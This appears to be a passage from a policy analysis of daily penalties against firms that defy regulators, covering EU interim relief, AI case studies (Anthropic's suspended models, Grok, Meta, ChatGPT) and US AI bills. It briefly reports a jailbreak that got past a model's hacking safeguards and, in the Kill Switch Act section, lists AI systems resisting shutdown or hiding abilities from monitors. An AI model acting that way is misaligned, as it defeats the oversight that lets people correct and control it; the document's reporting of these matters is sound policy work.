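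Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes. *FCC v. AT&T* reduced that danger in 2026, so a US agency can still be the one to count the days a firm disobeys, as long as the firm doesn't have to pay before a jury trial.

### Interim relief in the EU

EU law is stricter about time. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a lawsuit against a Commission decision does not suspend it. The firm has to ask the president of the General Court for interim relief, and it must show that:

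- its case is reasonably strong at first sight, which lawyers call a prima facie case;
- the matter is urgent, because the firm would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment;
- its interest in waiting outweighs the public interest in immediate compliance.

Most firms that ask a judge to suspend a decision fail to show urgency. Judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable harm unless the loss threatens the firm's survival, because money can be repaid later. Microsoft failed to show urgency in 2004, although the judge accepted that it had a serious case.

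The table lists well-known applications by technology and data firms to the EU courts. It is not a complete count.

| Year | Firm | What it wanted suspended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | IMS Health, a supplier of drug sales data | An emergency order to license its way of organising the data | Suspended |
| 2004 | Microsoft | The order to share server information | Refused |
| 2017 | Qualcomm | A demand for information, backed by €580,000 a day | Refused |
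| 2020 | Facebook | A demand for documents, backed by €8 million a day | Suspended for sensitive personal documents until the Commission handled them separately |
| 2023 | Amazon | A duty to publish a database of its advertisements | Suspended, then reinstated on appeal six months later |
| 2024 | ByteDance | Its designation as a gatekeeper | Refused |

Only IMS Health got everything it wanted, and Facebook got part. National courts have ruled similarly. An Oslo court refused to block Norway's ban on Meta's advertising, and a US court denied Yahoo a stay, but a Rotterdam judge suspended part of the Dutch order against Apple. Firms won and kept at least a partial suspension in three of these nine cases.

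Those three wins are few but important. Apple's suspension lasted three and a half years and covered its commission, the most valuable part of the order. IMS Health won against an emergency order that the Commission had issued on an untested legal theory, before finishing its investigation. Courts may be more likely to suspend an order that an authority issues early, on incomplete evidence, than one it issues after finishing its case.

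An application to suspend an order can delay enforcement even if it fails. Microsoft applied in June 2004, and the Commission agreed not to enforce the order until the judge had ruled. The judge rejected the application almost six months later.

A firm that loses in court may still get its penalty reduced once it has complied, as Microsoft did with both of its daily penalties. Article 76 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced by Prighter, also lets the Commission reduce the final sum for large online platforms. A firm that appeals against the final sum can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying, so it keeps the use of its money. If it pays and then wins, it gets the money back with interest, under a 2024 Court of Justice judgment in a case about Deutsche Telekom.

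### What each way of delaying costs

| Method | Does the penalty keep growing? | Main cost to the firm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek a stay | Yes, unless a judge grants it | Legal fees | Thunder Basin, which won an injunction from a judge with no power to issue it |
| Dispute jurisdiction | Yes, but a win cancels it | The whole sum if the firm loses | Facebook, which overturned Belgium's first order in 2016 |
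| Dispute what compliance means | Usually | Every day of the argument, if the regulator charges for them later | Microsoft, which argued for years over a "reasonable" price |
| Offer partial fixes | Only if the regulator keeps counting while it studies them | Work that the firm may have to redo | Google in Turkey, whose first revised contracts the authority rejected |
| Wait out a cap | No, once the penalty reaches the cap | The cap, and perhaps a larger penalty in a new order | Apple in the Netherlands, which improved its offer the day after reaching €50 million |
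| Refuse to pay from abroad | Yes, on paper | Assets and business in that country | Clearview AI in France |
| Seek political help | Yes | Lobbying, and a worse relationship with the regulator | 4chan, whose lawyers asked the Trump administration to act against Ofcom |

Applying for a stay is nearly always worth the money. Suppose a firm earns €2 million a day from conduct a regulator has ordered it to stop, and the main lawsuit will take two years. A stay that suspends the order until judgment is worth €1.46 billion. Even if the chance of getting one is only 5%, the application is worth €73 million, far more than the lawyers cost. The firm can also comply while it waits for a decision on the stay, so that it owes nothing if the judge refuses. Regulators should therefore expect an application whenever an order restricts a profitable activity, even when the firm's case is weak.

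Disputing jurisdiction costs more, because the firm normally has to disobey the order while it argues and owes the full accrued penalty if it loses. Refusing to comply from abroad is expensive mainly for a firm with customers in the country, as X found in Brazil. Arguing about what compliance means or offering partial fixes costs the least when the regulator stops adding to the penalty during the talks.

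Firms can also use these methods one after another, as Apple did in the Dutch case.

### Should the penalty grow during review?

The argument for letting a daily penalty grow while a firm contests it comes partly from American coal mining. Until 1977, a mine operator could contest a safety penalty inside the government and then contest it again from the beginning in federal court. Judges were slow to schedule these trials and the Justice Department was reluctant to bring them, so penalties went uncollected. In 1972 a dam broke at a mine on Buffalo Creek in West Virginia and killed 125 people. The government had assessed more than $1.5 million in penalties against the mine, and the operator had paid none of it. A Senate committee concluded that a penalty changes behaviour only if the operator pays it soon after the violation.

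Buffalo Creek is evidence about slow collection more than about accrual, because the penalties there had already grown large and had no effect. But if a lawsuit stopped the penalty from growing, firms would have even more reason to delay. Any firm with a profitable practice could sue, keep the profit and owe no penalty for the months the case took.

A firm that obeys a mistaken order, however, bears the cost of complying. Scalia observed in *Thunder Basin* that following a rule later found invalid almost always leaves a company with costs it cannot recover. He still thought Congress could make firms wait for a ruling, since otherwise nearly every rule could be challenged before anyone had broken it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, complained that the General Electric decision forces companies through expensive litigation just to get a hearing.

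Justice Samuel Alito made a more convincing objection in *Sackett*. The EPA could wait as long as it liked before suing, while the potential fines could reach millions. An agency should not be able to increase a debt by waiting. This objection is much weaker where the firm can start the case itself, as firms can in the EU and American landowners have been able to since *Sackett*.

The review clauses of the AI bills now before Congress raise the same choice about whether a daily penalty should keep running while a firm contests it. Lawmakers can also compromise, and each compromise weakens the penalty by a different amount.

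A good-faith defence, like the one in the Superfund law, cancels the penalty if the firm had a sound reason to refuse. It protects honest litigants but weakens the penalty as a deterrent. Take the firm that gains €2 million a day from delay, faces a daily penalty of €3 million and gives itself a 40% chance of winning. If it also expects a judge to excuse it in two out of three cases that it loses, it expects to pay only 20% of the time. The expected penalty falls to €0.6 million a day, and the regulator would have to charge more than €10 million a day to make delay unprofitable. A court could limit this effect by ending the defence once a judge has refused a stay, since by then the firm has had a judge's preliminary view of its case.

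Expedited review shortens the period in which the penalty accrues without changing the daily rate. The US surveillance court denied Yahoo's request for a stay within two weeks of ordering it to comply. Disputes over technical facts, such as the railway costs in *Young* or the value of Microsoft's protocols, are harder to decide quickly, and a judge who hurries them is more likely to get them wrong.

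Under accrual with a refund, the firm pays as the penalty accrues and gets the money back with interest if it wins. The firm in the example would then permanently lose the money only if it lost the case, so a daily penalty of about €3.4 million would be enough to make delay unprofitable. However, a small firm could run out of cash before it won. In the United States, *Jarkesy* would also stop many agencies from demanding daily payments before a jury trial, so a judge would have to order the payments, as judges already do in civil contempt.

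## What happened when authorities ordered an AI system to stop?

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, took its two newest models offline within five hours of receiving an order from the US Commerce Department in June 2026. The order carried no daily penalty. Authorities have used daily penalties in other AI cases, against xAI over its chatbot Grok in the Netherlands and against Meta over its use of posts to train its models in Brazil. Neither firm stopped as quickly or as visibly as Anthropic.

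### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: offline the same evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against that use, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations to defend their own systems. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

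| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | The White House phones Anthropic about the models | About 4 hours before |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | 0 |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline for everyone | Under 5 hours |
| 16 June | Talks reach an impasse | 4 days |
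| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government | 11 days |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 19 days |

Reports disagree about the source of the 90-minute deadline. The Miami Herald, citing Axios, reported that the White House set it by phone that afternoon, hours before the letter. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* puts the call at about 1 p.m. But TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that, according to the customer that sued, the department had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to obey the order itself. If the deadline came by phone, it ran out at about 2:30 p.m. while Anthropic was still arguing, and the company acted only once it had a formal order.

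The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use the models. It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone and left its older ones running.

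### The penalties behind the letter

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Neither penalty grows by the day. Under the export-control statute (U.S. Code, *Penalties*), a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil fine for each violation, but only after offering a hearing. *Penalties*, from the department's export-control bureau (BIS), gives the civil maximum since January 2025 as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

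The official list of these maximums, on the regulations site eCFR, also includes a fine for late trade statistics that grows with "each day's delinquency". Congress therefore had an example of a daily fine in a related field but did not use one for export controls, though the AI bills drafted since then would use daily fines.

A penalty per violation can still grow faster than any daily rate discussed so far. If the department counted each foreign user as one violation, 10,000 users would expose Anthropic to up to $3.7 billion in penalties, and the company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It is doubtful that a court would accept that count. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it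 had said that remote use of software was not an export. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Under the delay rule, the chance of ever paying a fine may have been modest, yet Anthropic obeyed the same evening. The non-financial threats probably explain this better. Executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves. The department can also issue a temporary denial order without hearing the firm first, which bars other businesses from taking part in the firm's export transactions for up to 180 days. Anthropic had just filed to go public, so a long fight with its own government would have harmed it far more than pausing sales of two models it had launched three days earlier.

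### Reasons and objections

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. He cited a power to control technology that could help an adversary's military intelligence, and officials told Anthropic that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a concern about unauthorised Chinese access. The government had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms firm, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been only the last of several reasons.

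In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic mainly objected that the government had overreacted. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the flaws found with it were minor, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set by statute.

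Anthropic's later tests supported its factual claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it added that government researchers who examined the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what would make him lift the order, and whether he had skipped a required consultation between agencies (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The department's undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no such review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department often sends private letters of this type, usually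 about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

### How the halt ended

Anthropic did not fight the order in court, but Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Asked about the suit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

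Three days later Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and exempted a list of organisations from the Mythos 5 controls (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

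Negotiating probably got the models back sooner than suing would have. It also left the government with commitments that go well beyond the jailbreak. Customers such as Legion had no part in the talks, even though they bore much of the harm.

### Grok: €100,000 a day for each of three companies

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that people on X could use Grok to edit any picture posted there, and many used it to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 seemed to depict children. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes the events that followed.

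| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying users |
| 14–20 January | X and xAI announce further safeguards for pictures of real people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act |
| 4 February | Offlimits, a Dutch foundation against online sexual abuse, demands that the companies stop |
| 19 February | Offlimits applies to the Amsterdam court for an urgent ruling |
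| 9 March | Offlimits uses Grok to make a video of a real man undressing |
| 12 March | The court hears the case |
| 26 March | The judge bans the images and attaches a daily penalty |

xAI and X said they wanted the same thing as Offlimits. Their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images, listed the January safeguards and complained that Offlimits would not share the prompts it had used. Once they had the prompts they tried them, and reported that Grok refused. They also argued that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool, and that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance.

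The judge found the last point hard to reconcile with the claim that Grok could not make child abuse images. The safeguards also did not seem to cover the separate Grok app, and the companies had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because doing so is illegal. Above all, Offlimits had made its video three days after the lawyers' categorical denial. The judge imposed the penalty because the companies kept denying a problem despite evidence of it, and noted that they would owe nothing if their safeguards worked as they claimed.

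xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company each face €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to €10 million each. Some summaries, including one from the European Audiovisual Observatory, mention a single cap of €10 million, but the judgment sets three. All three companies together could owe €300,000 a day and reach €30 million after 100 days. There was no grace period. Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing how it has complied, and pays the same daily sum if it doesn't, so Offlimits can claim money from a silent company without having to catch Grok making an image.

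The daily charge is the same however many banned images get through. Suppose users ask Grok for banned images 10,000 times a day and its filters stop 99.9% of the requests. Ten succeed, and xAI owes €100,000. If the filters stopped 99.99%, one would succeed, and xAI would owe the same amount. Since xAI concedes that no filter is perfect, the only certain way to end the charge is to remove the feature. If some images get through every day, the penalty gives xAI no reason to reduce their number unless it can reduce them to zero.

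The ban covers undressed images of people who live in the Netherlands. Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, so Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI may not offer the function anywhere. As with Anthropic and nationality, a developer that cannot tell which people an order covers has to apply one country's order to everyone.

### What happened after the judgment

xAI's Dutch lawyer referred questions about the ruling to the company (Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026)). The judge made the order enforceable at once, so an appeal would not by itself stop the penalty. Neither Offlimits nor the companies appear to have announced a payment. Nor did the judge appoint anyone to test Grok, as the European Commission did with Microsoft's documentation, so the case has no confirmed compliance date. Under the Benelux six-month rule,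 any charge from the last days of March lapsed at the end of September unless Offlimits had pursued it or could not have known of the breach.

xAI still faced legal pressure after the order. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). Her claim is evidence that she did not trust the existing safeguards, but it doesn't establish that xAI was disobeying the Dutch judge.

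Offlimits sued because it found regulators too slow, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). The court ruled 35 days after the application. The European Commission opened its investigation before Offlimits sent its demand, and more than ten months later *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described it as a test of whether the EU could enforce its rules. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that same week.

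### Brazil: Meta's AI training

On 26 June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI models on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the change immediately and set a penalty of R$50,000 a day, the same rate that X would ignore that August. The ANPD thought that Meta had explained the change badly, made it too hard for people to object and was putting children's data at risk. Meta called the order a step backwards for innovation and asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused, but gave Meta a few more working days to prove that it had complied.

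On 17 July, 15 days after the order, Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, although the ANPD had not asked it to. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days. In return, Meta promised to notify users, make objecting easier and leave out the data of people under 18.

Facebook alone had about 102 million users in Brazil, so the daily penalty came to roughly a twentieth of a centavo per user. It would have taken 1,000 days to reach R$50 million, the most that Brazil's data protection law allows for one infringement. Meta's stronger reason to settle was that it wanted permission to train on the data for years.

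Events in Europe that June support this reading. The Irish authority, which cannot impose daily penalties, asked Meta to postpone the same kind of training on Europeans' posts, and Meta agreed before the training began. Meta started the training in Europe about a year later.

In early 2026, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer office told X to keep the chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented.

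### Italy: two orders, no daily penalty

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop using Italians' personal data in ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of chat titles and payment details. The order took effect immediately. OpenAI had 20 days to describe its remedies and risked an ordinary GDPR fine.

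OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the day after the order, although it said it believed it was following the law. In April 2023 the Garante listed the changes it required. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to training and an age check. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine.

In late January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data at once. The app had already disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores, but people who had installed it or who used the website could still reach the chatbot. The Garante had the same legal powers as in 2023 but was much less able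 to enforce them against DeepSeek. Clearview AI escaped the French penalty for the same reason.

### Comparing the speeds

| Case | Sanction behind the order | When the service stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Ordinary fine | 1 day | Service back after 29 days |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | R$50,000 a day | AI tools off on day 15; no outside check on the training | Order lifted after 59 days |
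| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Ordinary fine | App gone from stores before the order; website stayed up | No agreement like OpenAI's |
| Grok, Netherlands, 2026 | €100,000 a day for each company | No confirmed date | Ban not limited in time |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Prison, fines per violation, loss of export rights | Under 5 hours | Controls lifted after 18 days |

The two quickest halts were not backed by a daily penalty. This is good evidence that a daily penalty is unnecessary when the developer is within the authority's reach and wants to stay in its market. But the orders asked for different things, so the comparison does not show that daily penalties slow firms down. Anthropic and OpenAI could obey by cutting off access, which every customer would notice. Meta had to keep certain data out of its training, and xAI had to prevent some images while keeping the rest of the product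 running. Both tasks take longer than a shutdown and are much harder to check from outside.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped first and negotiated afterwards, and Meta's withdrawal of its AI tools fits the same pattern. None of the three had to give up its business, and each could expect to restore the service once it had satisfied the authority. A developer that expected a halt to be permanent, or to let a rival take the market, would have much more to gain by refusing. DeepSeek did refuse, but it was out of the Garante's reach, so its case doesn't show how a daily charge would affect a defiant firm with local assets.

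The sample is also small and probably skewed. Two of the five orders came from one Italian authority, and four of the five targets were American. The Commerce Department never published its letter to Anthropic, and the public learned of it because Anthropic announced the shutdown. This comparison might therefore miss firms that quietly obeyed or ignored such letters.

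## What would current laws and bills charge an AI developer per day?

The European Commission can already charge OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it disobeys certain orders about the chatbot. In the United States, two House bills from July 2026 would set maximum penalties of $10 million and $20 million a day for a developer that ignores an emergency order to halt a model. Congress had not passed either bill by early December 2026.

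A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. A daily charge of $10 million would be about 7% of that. The $250,000 daily fine that the Justice Department proposed against Yahoo in 2008 would be about 0.2%.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act reserves its toughest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The daily penalties for these services have reached ChatGPT since August 2026. Under Article 76, the Commission can use a periodic penalty payment to make a firm:

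- answer a formal demand for information;
- submit to an inspection;
- obey interim measures;
- keep commitments that the Commission has made binding;
- correct an infringement after a final decision.

Interim measures come closest to an emergency order. The Commission can impose them if the firm appears at first sight to be breaking the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The $50 billion developer could be charged up to about $6.8 million for each day it disobeyed.

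The Commission must give a firm at least 14 days to comment before adopting a penalty decision, so the daily charge may start later than the order. A daily penalty can start on the same day as an urgent order only if the Commission has prepared both in advance. The Act regulates services that firms offer to the public, so the Commission has no authority under it over a model that a developer is still training or uses only inside the company.

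### The AI Act has fines but no daily rate

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does cover the model itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 219 days of penalties at the Digital Services Act's maximum daily rate.

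This is an ordinary fine. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when describing how the Commission should set amounts, but it neither gives the Commission power to impose one nor sets a rate. The best-known changes in the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act were later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that digitally undress people, and neither adds a daily charge for models. If the Commission tried to charge a model developer by the day, it would face the objection that defeated Norway's daily penalty against Meta, when the appeals board wanted clearer legal authority.

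The fine would still depend partly on how long the infringement lasted, as competition fines do. Member states write their own penalty rules for most other AI systems, so a national regulator may be able to impose a daily penalty where the Commission cannot.

### The FRONTIER Act: who can order what

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Section 8 of the July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

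The definition of catastrophic risk is fairly narrow. The model must pose a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

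The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing that the danger is too imminent. Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a new Under Secretary for AI Security who would write the Act's rules, but the Secretary would only have to consult this officer about an emergency order and could reject the advice.

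An order would bind the developer as soon as the government serves it. It must include a timeline for compliance, which serves as the grace period, and the bill lets the Secretary decide how long that is. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

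The table shows the timetable for a developer that gets no grace period and never complies. The last column gives the most a court could charge for a single continuing violation.

| Days after service | Event | Maximum penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | $0 |
| 10 | Last day to ask the department for a hearing | $100 million |
| 40 | The department must have ruled, if the developer asked on day 10 | $400 million |
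| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | $450 million |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it | $1.35 billion |

A developer can shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing on day 1. The department must then rule by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling, on day 38 at the latest. At the hearing, the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary must make a full written finding to issue a final order, and a new one for each renewal of up to 90 days.

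### When a developer could go to court

No court could review or pause a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that thinks the Secretary has the facts wrong would have to wait for the final order, and by then it could face a maximum penalty of $450 million for each violation. It is also doubtful that any court could review a provisional order that lapsed without a final one, though the developer might still owe a penalty for disobeying it.

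After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in effect during the suit unless the judge paused it. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the developer could not dispute its lawfulness again when the government later sued for the penalty. The due-process cases limit penalties so heavy that they deter companies from contesting an order in court, so the 45 days without ordinary review are probably the part of section 8 most open to challenge.

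The penalty would be at most $10 million a day for each violation. The Attorney General would have to sue for the money, and a judge would then set the amount. Section 8 sets no minimum and lists no factors for the judge to weigh. In the ExxonMobil case, the judge first chose 3.5% of the maximum. At the same ratio, 45 days of defiance would cost about $16 million, which the $50 billion developer earns in under three hours.

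The number of violations could matter as much as the number of days, as it did when the FCC fined AT&T. An order can cover both public access to a model and its use inside the company. If a judge counted those as two violations, the maximum penalty would double to $20 million a day.

The Attorney General could also ask the same court for an injunction. The judge would have to grant it if the Attorney General proved that the developer had violated the order or was about to, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. If the developer disobeyed, it would be in contempt, and the judge could add a coercive daily fine like Twitter's. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or directed others to, would also risk up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The criminal penalties threaten managers personally and the injunction could lead to a known daily rate,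 so together they may do more to secure compliance than the $10 million maximum.

Other breaches of the Act, such as failures to report, would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk.

Trahan has revised the bill since July. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, the new version would still let the government block dangerous models but would not override stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers in three areas, including the reporting of safety incidents. The daily penalty amounts could also change.

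### The AI Kill Switch Act: a higher maximum and an earlier day in court

The other House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency. It would cover firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing cost more than $100 million.

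Such a firm would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department could then order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include:

- unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
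- concealment, by the system, of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The department's power therefore depends on something that has already happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act's depends on a future danger. The department's power requires a lower death toll, but the department could not act just because tests suggested that a model might help somebody build a weapon.

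A violation of the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and any other violation up to $2 million. The department would have to give the firm notice and an opportunity for a hearing before charging either sum. Penalties would still accrue during that process, since the department could charge for every day on which the violation occurred. It would also have to consider the firm's culpability, its record and any good-faith efforts to comply, so the final sum could be far below the maximum.

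Because the department would assess the penalty itself, the bill would probably need to ensure that nobody has to pay before a jury trial, the feature that saved the FCC's fines in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the government to go to court from the start.

A firm would have 48 hours after the order to ask the department to reconsider. The order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. By day 7, the maximum penalty would be $140 million. The firm could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days to ask for a review of the order. Nothing in the bill requires it to go to the department first, so it could reach a judge weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act.

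The bill would also not count a violation that is minor or results from a technical defect, if the firm corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Thirty days at $20 million a day comes to $600 million, so firms would have good reason to describe a partial shutdown as a technical defect. Suppose a developer closes its website and app but leaves one business connection open. It could call the open connection an oversight, fix it on day 29 and owe nothing. The department could answer that an open connection to a dangerous model is not minor, but the exception also covers technical defects, and the bill sets no limit on how serious such a defect may be.

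On the other hand, the Kill Switch Act would require the firm to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department to verify this through an audit, the system's usage data, an inspection or other forensic work. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require such checks.

### A minimum of $1 million a day

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a smaller daily penalty that no judge could reduce. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of systems above the 10^26 threshold to join a Department of Energy testing programme and give it whatever it needed, which could include code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A firm that refused could not deploy its system.

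The fine for violating either duty is "not less than $1,000,000 per day". The bill sets no maximum, and it does not name the official who would impose the fine or list any grounds for reducing it. A developer that refused to comply for a year would owe at least $365 million.

The minimum of $1 million a day looks weak against the $50 billion developer, which takes in that much about every eleven minutes. Unlike a maximum, though, it would let the firm know the least it would owe. Forty-five days of refusal would cost at least $45 million, nearly three times what the firm would owe under the FRONTIER Act if a judge applied the ExxonMobil ratio. The bill that sets the minimum would not give anyone power to halt a model in an emergency. Its ban on deployment applies to firms that have not cooperated with the testing, so a firm that cooperated could go on selling a model that tested badly.

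A longer draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has a title with matching section headings, including one on the obligation to participate and its penalties.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Their announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes plans for civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" but gives no amounts, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording. According to Transformer, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could matter more than the size of any daily charge, because an evaluator on site could see whether a model was still running internally, which raises the chance that a firm pays (*p*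 in the delay rule).

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported. Transformer writes that it would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A daily penalty would deter violations more easily under a rule like this, because a firm without approval has no customers for the new model yet and so gains less from each day of disobedience than a firm whose model is already in wide use.

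### The same sums for a large and a small developer

The figures in the table are for a single violation by a developer that defies an order for 45 days or, under the Senate bill, refuses to cooperate for 45 days. Percentages are shares of average daily revenue.

| Law or bill | Charge per day | Developer with $50 billion a year | Developer with $500 million a year | 45 days, larger developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
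| Digital Services Act | Up to 5% of daily turnover | 5% | 5% | $308 million |
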